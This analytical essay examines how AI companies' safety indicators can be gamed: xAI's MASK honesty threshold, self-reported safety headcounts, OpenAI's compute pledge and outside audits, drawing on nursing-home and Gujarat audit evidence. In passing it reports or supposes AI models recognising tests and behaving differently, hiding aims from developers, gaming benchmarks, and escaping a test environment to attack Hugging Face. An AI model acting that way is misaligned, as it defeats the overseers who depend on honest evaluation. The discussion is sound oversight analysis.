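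Training is another possible cause. While training Grok 4.20, xAI used a language model to judge how bad a behaviour was and lowered the reward to match, sometimes in "targeted environments" built to provoke the behaviour. Developers who want an honest model should do something like this. But if the environments closely resembled MASK, whose questions are public, the model could learn to recognise such questions without becoming more honest elsewhere. xAI does not say what the environments contained, and nothing in the cards shows that it trained on MASK itself.

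xAI may also have set the limit at a level that would not constrain its releases. It knew, or could have known, that Grok 4 was under the limit, and none of the model cards from August 2025 to April 2026 reports that xAI held back a model because of its MASK result. Three of the six results from 2025 lie between 46% and 49%. Such clustering can be a sign of gaming, but six results are too few to show it. If xAI did choose a limit that it expected its models to pass, it misjudged, since two of the six results exceeded it. The record fits a rule that had little influence on releases at least as well as one designed to be passed.

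Outsiders could separate some of these explanations without xAI's help. MASK is public, so anyone with access to Grok 4.5 could test it on the original version, and researchers could apply the new grading to answers from an older Grok model while it remains available. Comparing these results with the published figures would show how much of the fall came from the model and how much from the grading. Reviewers who do not know which model wrote each answer could check a sample of the answers excused as role-play. To find out whether training had targeted the test, researchers would need questions xAI had never seen that put the model under different kinds of pressure. Only xAI's internal records could show why it chose one half and whether the limit ever delayed a release.

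### Does MASK have anything to do with loss of control?

All of this matters less if MASK was the wrong measure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post from about two weeks after the framework's release, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The worry about loss of control is that a capable model might hide its aims or abilities from its developers so that it can act on them later. MASK mostly tests whether a model will say something false when the situation calls for it. A model could do badly on MASK because it is too obedient, which is nearly the opposite problem, and a scheming model that realised it was being tested could answer honestly. xAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that a system may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

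The objection is strong but probably goes too far. Developers increasingly rely on models to report on their own work, which is unsafe if a model contradicts what it believes whenever there is something to gain. So a high dishonesty rate is a reason for concern, even though a low one is weak evidence of safety.

The objection also supports xAI's case on Grok Code Fast 1, because a 71.9% rate on a nearly irrelevant test is weak evidence of danger. But xAI had chosen the test to set its limit for this risk, and it excused the result by saying that people would use the model for programming. At the end of the post, its author questioned why coding by AI agents should fall outside loss of control. Such agents run commands on real computers, so they can go wrong in more ways than a model in a chat window.

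### What a benchmark leaves to the company

The Grok cards show that before a company gets a benchmark result, it chooses the version of the model, the system prompt, whether the model reasons first and which modes to test. xAI gave no MASK rate for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK has to replace the system prompt and this interferes with the copies' instructions. xAI offered users that mode anyway, although its framework still required a MASK rate below one half for deployment.

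A company also decides which benchmark becomes a limit, and its models can get worse on the others. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, the reported dishonesty rate fell from 43% to 27%. But the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a test in which hostile text tries to hijack the model, rose from 2% to 33%, and the rate of compliance on AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, rose from 14% to 30%. Engineers may have focused on the behaviour that had a limit, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict, or xAI may have tested the two models with different safeguards switched on. The Grok 4.20 card prints the older model's dishonesty rate beside the new one but omits its AgentDojo and AgentHarm results, so a reader has to find the August 2025 card to notice the change. The Grok 4.1 card has the same layout, and the comparisons it printed made the newer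 model look worse.

Even a benchmark that nobody has tampered with may miss what a model does when it is not being tested. In 9% of the audit scenarios, Grok 4.20 stated that it might be in a test. xAI cautions that the model may also have noticed this in other scenarios without mentioning it.

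## Safety headcounts and compute pledges

Hiring people and buying chips usually costs more than raising a benchmark score, so outsiders may treat the size of a company's safety team, or the team's share of computing power, as stronger evidence of the company's priorities. But the company normally supplies these figures itself, and outsiders seldom see the records behind them. US nursing home ratings also relied partly on staffing figures the homes reported themselves for about a decade, until the government replaced those reports with payroll records in 2018.

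### What payroll records showed about nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the US public health insurance program for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. It starts from the result of an on-site inspection. Before 2018, it then adjusted that result using staffing and quality measures that the homes reported themselves. Five stars in either area added a star to the overall rating, and one star in either took a star away. A home that inspectors had given three stars could therefore reach five through its self-reported data.

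Nursing homes had a financial incentive to get more stars. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, cite research showing that one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6%. Among the 1,219 California homes in their own data, average profit per resident per day was $10.44 at three stars and $16.88 at five.

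Nursing homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, and some could guess when the inspectors would come. In April 2018 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began using daily payroll records instead. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the two methods for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12%. According to Physician's Weekly, Harvard University researchers found that average payroll hours were lower than reported hours for every type of staff and every category of owner.

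This does not mean that seven homes in ten had lied. CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and had different rules for recording nurses' hours, and an industry spokesman likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. If the new rules are stricter, even an honest home's figure would fall. David Grabowski of Harvard, one of the researchers, thought the comparison fair because Medicare uses both figures for the same purpose. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), he said the figures probably fell because payroll records replaced the homes' own reports and because staffing had been abnormally high around inspections. In the daily data, staffing rises before inspectors arrive and returns to normal after they leave.

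Huang and Hirth measured such a rise in Oklahoma, where staffing was 6.3% higher during inspections between 2007 and 2012. Suppose every American home had raised staffing by that much throughout its two-week reporting period. A home that normally provided 3.50 hours of care per resident per day would have truthfully reported 3.72. For its figure to fall 12% when payroll data arrived, it would have had to report 3.98. On these assumptions, real but temporary staffing explains a little under half of the fall, and overstated hours or changed rules explain the rest. This is a rough guide, because one state's figure may not hold for the country.

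The temporary rise in staffing is an unusual kind of gaming because residents got more care while it lasted. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes responded to inspections with more and better-qualified staff, and that care improved. The homes also admitted fewer people and temporarily discharged more, which raises the number of staff per resident without hiring. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, staffing returned to its earlier level as soon as the inspection ended. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that residents' survival followed the same cycle, which suggests that some residents died because homes made less effort between inspections. They estimate that making inspections unpredictable would increase homes' effort as much as holding 10% more inspections.

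Han and colleagues had looked for inflated reports before payroll data were available. They reasoned that a home with honestly good figures should also do well with inspectors, that year or the next. In their records for 2009 to 2013, the correlation between self-reported and inspected stars was only about 0.2 within the same year, and −0.094 between self-reported stars and the next year's inspection. The stars that homes gained through their own reports mostly did not indicate better homes. Among homes with the same inspection rating, those with added stars drew about as many complaints to California's health department as those without, except among homes to which inspectors had given four stars.

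To estimate how many nursing homes had inflated their figures, the study first picked out 1,345 yearly records that looked honest because the home had gained no star from its own reports and had drawn few complaints. It used these to predict the highest rating that each of the other 3,033 records could plausibly have reached. The actual rating was higher in 184 cases, about 6%. A less strict cut-off gave 379 cases, or 12.5%. Chief Healthcare Executive gives a range of 6% to 8.5% for the version published in a journal.

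Both numbers depend on the model, since Han and colleagues never observed a false report. A weak correlation can also mean that inspectors look at different things from those the homes report. Han and colleagues also cite a rise in the share of homes with four or five stars overall, from 35% to 55% in five years, while the distribution of inspection stars did not move. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Medicare grades inspections on a curve, with five stars only for the best tenth in each state, so that distribution would have stayed much the same even if every home had improved. Using payroll data, *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found higher staffing at homes with better inspection ratings.

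CMS paired the new records with penalties. Under its *Transition to Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Staffing Measures* (2018), a nursing home gets one star for staffing and loses a star overall for a quarter if it sends no data, if an audit finds its data significantly wrong, or if it reports seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse. The agency treats missing information as a sign of low staffing. KFF Health News found that by July 2018, 1,387 of 15,616 homes had the lowest staffing rating for one of these reasons.

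Some weaknesses remained after the change. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, has pointed out that homes still submit the payroll data themselves. Quarterly averages also hide days with low staffing. In 2018, 7% of homes reported at least 30 days on which staffing fell below a federal requirement. CMS continued to rate each home's staffing relative to that of other homes, so many kept their stars although their recorded staffing had dropped. Homes also continued to report most of the quality measures themselves, and research reviewed in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* found substantial underreporting on at least some of them. Even when payroll data are accurate, a poorly defined measure can mislead. According to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, a 2026 study, the official measures of staff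 turnover miss a growing number of short-term workers.

### Who counts as safety staff

Registered nurses are licensed, so Medicare and nursing homes agreed on who counted as one. People who study AI companies have no such standard, because nobody licenses AI safety researchers and each company decides for itself whom to call one.

Companies classify the same work differently. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests might belong to an "alignment" team at one company and a product team at another. A company can also change its safety headcount by reorganising. If it moves the department that removes spam and abusive content into its safety division, the division may double in size without anyone doing new work.

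Product safety covers harms that a released model does to its users or lets them do to others, such as encouraging self-harm or writing scams. Work on catastrophic risk includes testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it could deceive the people meant to control it. Both are worth doing, and some methods serve both, but a company could triple its product-safety staff after a scandal without learning anything new about whether its models could help with biological weapons.

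Fifty safety researchers who cannot get chips for their experiments and have no say in launches may change less than five who can delay a launch. Compute, the computing power a company uses to train, run and test its models, is therefore a useful second measure, and OpenAI once promised a specific amount of it for safety work.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

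Commentators soon shortened this. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month, wrote that the company would give the team 20% of its compute resources. The two versions can be very far apart. Let S be the compute that a company has secured on the day of such a pledge, and let it pay out the promised 0.2 × S evenly over four years, or 0.05 × S a year. If the company uses S in the first year and three times as much in each following year, the team's share of the company's compute would be

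5%, 1.7%, 0.6% and 0.2%,

or 0.5% over the whole period. The growth rate is invented, but any company that expands quickly can keep the literal promise with a small and shrinking share, while the public remembers one chip in five.

OpenAI seems not to have kept even a loose version of its compute pledge. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that its share of computing power never came close to the promised 20% and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

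These sources were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy with the company, but there were six of them and they described specific refusals. Their accounts do not show that OpenAI made the promise in bad faith. It may have meant to keep it and then found that its products needed every chip. Either way, the effect was the same for the researchers who joined because of the pledge and the journalists who repeated it. The announcement raised a safety indicator on the first day, but no one could have said for certain that OpenAI had broken the pledge until four years later.

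OpenAI said that it had folded the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this, though he agreed that critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who sit beside the people training the next model may find problems earlier than a separate team would, and may be more able to get them fixed. But they may also end up under managers whose main task is to finish that model. A headcount does not show which of these happened, because it may be the same in either case.

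### Mergers, new teams and missing numbers

OpenAI made a similar change in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's chief research officer told staff the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his job temporarily. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

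A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded one of these teams, Preparedness, at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The timing drew attention because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

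The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. In an article published before she asked OpenAI for comment, Constantin presents the real change as the loss of a single team that saw all the risks together. OpenAI could reply that Jain sees them all. Losing that overview would matter most for a model that is dangerous only through a combination of abilities, since the specialists in each ability might all judge their own part acceptable. An outsider who counted safety staff in June and again in September might have found no difference.

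Departures are easier to see than reporting lines. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists Heidecke, ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and chief futurist Joshua Achiam among recent departures. Several executives with no safety role, including the chief revenue officer, had also left, so the departures may reflect general turnover more than a retreat from safety.

The most direct attempt to get comparable headcounts is a question in the Future of Life Institute's survey for its AI Safety Index. The institute asked companies to name every team that focuses mainly on technical safety research, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once.

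Of the five companies that took part, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It put its Safety Center at "10+" and described the work as product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI named eight areas of work, including Preparedness, under Heidecke and Glaese, but this answer was soon out of date because Heidecke left in the month the Institute released its report. Anthropic listed several teams with links to their pages, including a safeguards research team introduced in 2025. Meta named an AI security team and a single team for preparedness, attack testing and alignment. The published table has no answer from Google DeepMind.

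The blanks weaken the case that companies are gaming this indicator. A company that wanted to impress graders could have used a generous definition to report a large number, and the Institute could not have checked it. Perhaps companies think the number is too small to be impressive, or that it would help competitors who want to hire the same people. They may also see little to gain, since no part of the Institute's grade depends directly on headcount. If investors or legislators began to ask for the figure, companies would have more reason to choose a definition that inflates it.

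In August 2026, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which shows how much a safety headcount depends on which jobs it includes. The engineers presumably stopped building features, so the move was more than a change of label. Better security makes it harder to steal a model, so part of the move bears on catastrophic risk. Reliability work mostly keeps the service available, and privacy work protects customers' data. It would be accurate to report that Anthropic had put 150 more people on protecting its systems and users, but not that it had added 150 safety researchers.

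### One company, three truthful shares

A hypothetical AI company has 2,000 employees, of whom 800 are researchers and engineers. Thirty of those 800 study catastrophic risks, 90 work on product safety and 60 work on security. Another 20 employees, who are not engineers, work on legal compliance. A further 220 engineers on other teams spend about 5% of their time on safety tasks, such as reviewing test results. The company could publish any of these figures.

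| What the company counts | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on catastrophic risk, out of all employees | 30 / 2,000 | 1.5% |
| Everyone in a safety, security or compliance team, out of all employees | 200 / 2,000 | 10% |
| Researchers and engineers who contribute to safety, out of all researchers and engineers | 400 / 800 | 50% |

Every figure is accurate, and the largest is 33 times the smallest. Most of the gap between 10% and 50% comes from counting people who do a little safety work and leaving non-technical staff out of the total. If the company counted the 220 engineers only for the time they spend on safety, they would equal 11 full-time staff, and the last share would drop from 50% to 24%.

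Now suppose that the company moves 150 engineers who had done no safety work into security, reliability and privacy, 50 to each. The share that counts only catastrophic-risk researchers stays at 1.5%. The share that counts whole teams rises from 10% to 12.5% if the company counts only the engineers who joined security, and to 17.5% if it also counts those who joined reliability and privacy. A reader who sees only 10% one year and 17.5% the next cannot tell that two thirds of the rise comes from a wider definition of safety.

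### What would make a figure checkable

The nursing-home records suggest several conditions under which a staffing or compute figure would mean something to an outsider.

1. The company publishes its definition with the figure and names the teams that it includes. It gives separate numbers for catastrophic risk, product safety and security.
2. It counts full-time equivalents, so that a person who spends a tenth of the week on safety adds 0.1.
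3. It states the total that it divides by. For compute, this means the chip-hours that the company used in a given period, adjusted for differences between chips, because the amount secured by a certain date soon becomes irrelevant.
4. The figure comes from records that the company keeps for other purposes. For staff, these are payroll and the accounts that assign salaries to departments. For compute, they are the logs of the software that allocates chips to jobs. Someone from outside can then check a sample.
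5. It covers the whole year and includes the lowest month, so that a burst of hiring or testing before a survey does not set the result.
6. After a reorganisation or a change of definition, the company recalculates the previous year's figure on the new basis.
7. Whoever publishes the comparison treats a missing figure as a low one, as CMS does.

Companies would object most to disclosing their total compute, since it reveals how large a model they can train. The share used for safety reveals much less, and an auditor bound by confidentiality could confirm it without publishing the total. Payroll records are less useful here than they were for the nursing homes, because they prove that someone works in a department called safety but not what that person does there. Compute logs have the same weakness, because someone has to decide whether a given training run was safety work.

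Some useful figures don't require agreement on what share of compute would be fair. A company could report how many requests for chips its catastrophic-risk researchers made in a year, how many its managers refused, and how long researchers waited for the rest. If OpenAI had published these figures for the Superalignment team, outsiders could have seen, within months, the refusals that Fortune's sources described. A company could still game the figures, for instance by discouraging researchers from making requests, so it would have to report the number of requests alongside the number of refusals.

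## Outside audits of AI companies

An outside auditor could check the payroll records and compute logs behind a company's safety figures without making them public. But an audit is also an indicator. Once customers, investors and legislators ask whether a company has been independently audited, the company benefits from being able to say yes. It can usually choose and pay the auditor, so a company that mainly wants to say it was audited can look for an auditor who will not examine much.

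Even an honest audit may reveal little. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors often cannot inspect an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its system for controlling that work. They check that procedures exist and that records show staff following them. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors need, which sometimes harms the work and sometimes leaves it unchanged. An auditor of an AI company might confirm that managers signed a risk assessment before every launch without learning whether the tests behind it could have detected a dangerous model.

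Power's argument is compatible with some audits finding real problems. Three years before the police raid on Siemens, KPMG found that employees had carried cash to Nigeria, but the company's managers ignored the finding. An experiment in India gives better evidence of when auditors tell the truth.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report, which also goes to the regulator. Auditors visit three times a year to sample waste water and chimney gases. On paper the rules are strict. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years and can lose them for inaccurate reports. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that submits no audit risks losing its water and electricity.

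*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Beforehand, regulators, auditors and factories had all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples, since factories in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000.

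The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes.

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
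- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of factories audited under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. Comparing their readings with the auditors' showed how inaccurate the ordinary reports were.

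Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust and soot in chimney gas, with 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers' rechecks found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. Because the true readings did not cluster below the limit, the rechecks ruled out two innocent explanations, that factories had cleaned up just enough to comply or that the regulator had set the limit where most of them already were. Factories may not have asked for every false figure. Auditors also reported too few very low readings, which suggests that some wrote down a plausible number to avoid the cost of measuring.

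The table combines all the water and air pollutants, using the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

A regulator who trusted the ordinary audits would have missed about 65% of the readings over the limit, compared with about 14% under the reformed system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where someone other than the factory paid them and might check their work. The difference was therefore not simply due to better auditors moving to the reformed system. Some false reporting continued after the reform. For dust and soot, 39% of the auditors' readings still lay in the narrow band below the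 limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely moved, so someone who judged the reform by that share would have concluded that it had done nothing.

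The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports led factories to clean up when the readings were likely to bring severe penalties. Without penalties, honest audits might have changed the reports but not the pollution.

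The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show which part caused the effects. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this part mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. A few very dirty factories in the ordinary group account for some of the fall in pollution, and when the researchers capped extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. In each group, about three factories in ten filed no audit in a given year. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

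The results also apply only partly to AI. A second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same instruments a few days later, and a second evaluator could similarly rerun a benchmark or recount the chip-hours in a compute log. But two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois became the first American state to require independent safety audits of AI companies when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies to companies that develop the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must have an audit every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and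 New York only require such companies to describe how they use outside parties.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result |
| What the auditor may see | The plant, on three visits a year | The same | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
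| Who receives the report | The factory and the regulator | The same | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| What may follow a bad finding | A fine, closure or loss of utilities | The same | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Illinois gives auditors better access than Gujarat did. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over whatever the auditor reasonably needs. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the lead auditor must sign the report and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

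However, the law leaves in place the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Fees that do not depend on the result prevent the crudest way of buying a favorable report, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Morrison Foerster's summary of the law describes penalties for developers but none for an auditor who signs a careless report, and it mentions no second check like the engineers' visits. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the largest penalty would be 0.6% of that revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. Even the state normally receives only the redacted report.

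A more basic problem is that the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed a framework that the company itself wrote. This is true whether the audit covers the Act's requirements in general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins, or only the section on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026), Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini. Like California's fines, the audit could therefore push companies towards vaguer promises, unless readers look at the framework as well as the verdict.

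The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which in Power's terms is auditing a system of control. This could be the most useful part of the report or the least useful. An auditor who interviews the engineers responsible for a launch may learn whether anyone could have stopped it, but sign-off forms show only that people signed them. Skadden reports that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that there were no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI.

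### Bills, an accord and embedded evaluators

California's legislators have considered regulating the people who check AI companies. The first version of SB 813, from 2025, proposed that the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. This would have given them reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, so the certificates' reliability would have depended heavily on how strictly the Attorney General supervised the certifiers. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a way for the public to report misconduct by AI auditors and a state register of auditors, though a register would not make anyone undergo an audit.

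On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. No court can enforce the accord, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings without a legal penalty under it. But journalists can hold the companies to their promise, and because the accord covers several companies at once, it is easier for each to agree to an audit.

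Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An evaluator who is present every day could see a rushed test or an overruled objection that would never appear in a report. But a promise to admit evaluators does not by itself settle who chooses or pays them, what they may publish, or whether the company must act on what they find.

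Embedding evaluators in a company may also make them less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more honestly under better incentives, but those auditors spent about three days a year at a factory. Rotating embedded evaluators would limit their attachment to the company but lose knowledge that takes months to build. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than one year. Someone other than the company would still have to assign them.

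### Four levels of assurance

An audit of an AI company can mean three weeks of testing one model or three years of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit report can tell how much confidence it justifies. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
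| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests several versions of one system and sees some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; sees internal documents, samples of training logs and compute records, and interviews staff | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
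| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year. They expected AAL-3 to be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, and only if substantial investment began soon.

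They concede that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, because the auditor largely takes the company's word. An AAL-1 report can still be useful, since it might find that a model readily writes working attack code or that a basic safeguard fails. But a company that passes at this level can truthfully advertise an independent audit that could not have caught it lying. Publishing the level alongside the verdict would prevent much of this confusion if readers learn what the levels mean.

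The levels also address cases where nobody lies, but an auditor is right about the system examined and wrong about the company. The flagship product may be well protected while a version for a particular customer, or a model that only staff use, is not. A company may change the filters around a model after the audit, or guard its public service carefully but its stored model weights badly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the whole company, including its chips and how its managers make decisions.

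### Keeping audits from becoming checklists

Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as a specific danger for AI audits. Rigid standards encourage box-ticking and quickly become outdated when the technology changes within months, while loose standards let companies look for an auditor who will give a favorable opinion. They propose fixing an audit's goals and letting its methods change. Auditors would work to published criteria but choose their own tests, and could widen the inquiry when something looked wrong. They could also register their questions and measure of success before seeing any results, which would make it harder to settle for a convenient finding afterwards.

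Under other proposals, companies would promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's private questions. The auditor could put distinctive marker text among the questions to help detect later whether a model had been trained on them. Because a company could undermine an audit by changing its system afterwards, each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions changed. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, much as Medicare does when a nursing home sends no payroll data.

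The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is an official body that audits the auditors. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The body could accredit auditors, punish bad ones and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The American precedent does not guarantee reliable audits. Duflo and colleagues argue that recent American experience shows how hard it is to keep financial reporting reliable without regulatory oversight, and even the reforms after Enron still let companies choose their own auditors.

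These measures add cost, and the marker text and private questions work only for tests of models. How closely an auditor examines a company's decisions depends more on judgement and on who will hire that auditor next.

### Who pays the evaluators

The outside organisations that test AI models get their funding from a mix of philanthropic grants and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. They don't name any evaluator that has softened a finding for money, but they are concerned about the incentives. Even an evaluator that takes no payment depends on the companies for access to the next model, so it has a reason to avoid an embarrassing report. Outsiders sometimes don't learn who did the testing.

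AI companies have few outside evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. They put METR at about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute, which does not need companies' money, has more than 100 technical staff. The usual rules on independence are hard to apply in such a small field. Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. If an AI auditor worked only for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 11% of its fees.

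Personal ties are a further problem, because many of the experts who could audit AI companies hold shares in them, often from previous jobs. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep disclosed shares. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They would allow exceptions, such as using a recent employee for a narrow technical task, because a strict rule might leave too few qualified people.

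Some audit arrangements are becoming more open. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on results. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release. METR has read an unredacted version of a company's safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, which gives outsiders some protection against selective editing.

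Scorecards already reward companies for giving outside evaluators access. Three of the six Risk Assessment indicators in the AI Safety Index concern independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, attributes OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment partly to its "diverse engagement with external testing". The institute also asks companies six survey questions about outside testing, but a company's own answers are weak evidence of whether its evaluators felt free to criticise it.

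Some of the people who grade companies also propose audits. Robert Trager, one of the Index's seven reviewers, is an author of the auditing paper, as are two members of SaferAI, whose ratings the Index uses. This overlap is no sign of bias towards the companies, but it means the Index's recommendation that Google DeepMind and Meta have independent audits is not wholly separate from the paper's proposal.

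Changing who pays auditors would address their financial tie to the companies they audit more directly than disclosure does. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possible sources of money. They recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers have a stake in knowing the true risk, although they may care most about the harms they have agreed to cover. A levy would resemble Gujarat's central fund, and even a small one could pay for many more audits. But Gujarat combined its fund with random assignment of auditors and surprise checks, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much.

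## How to tell improvement from gaming

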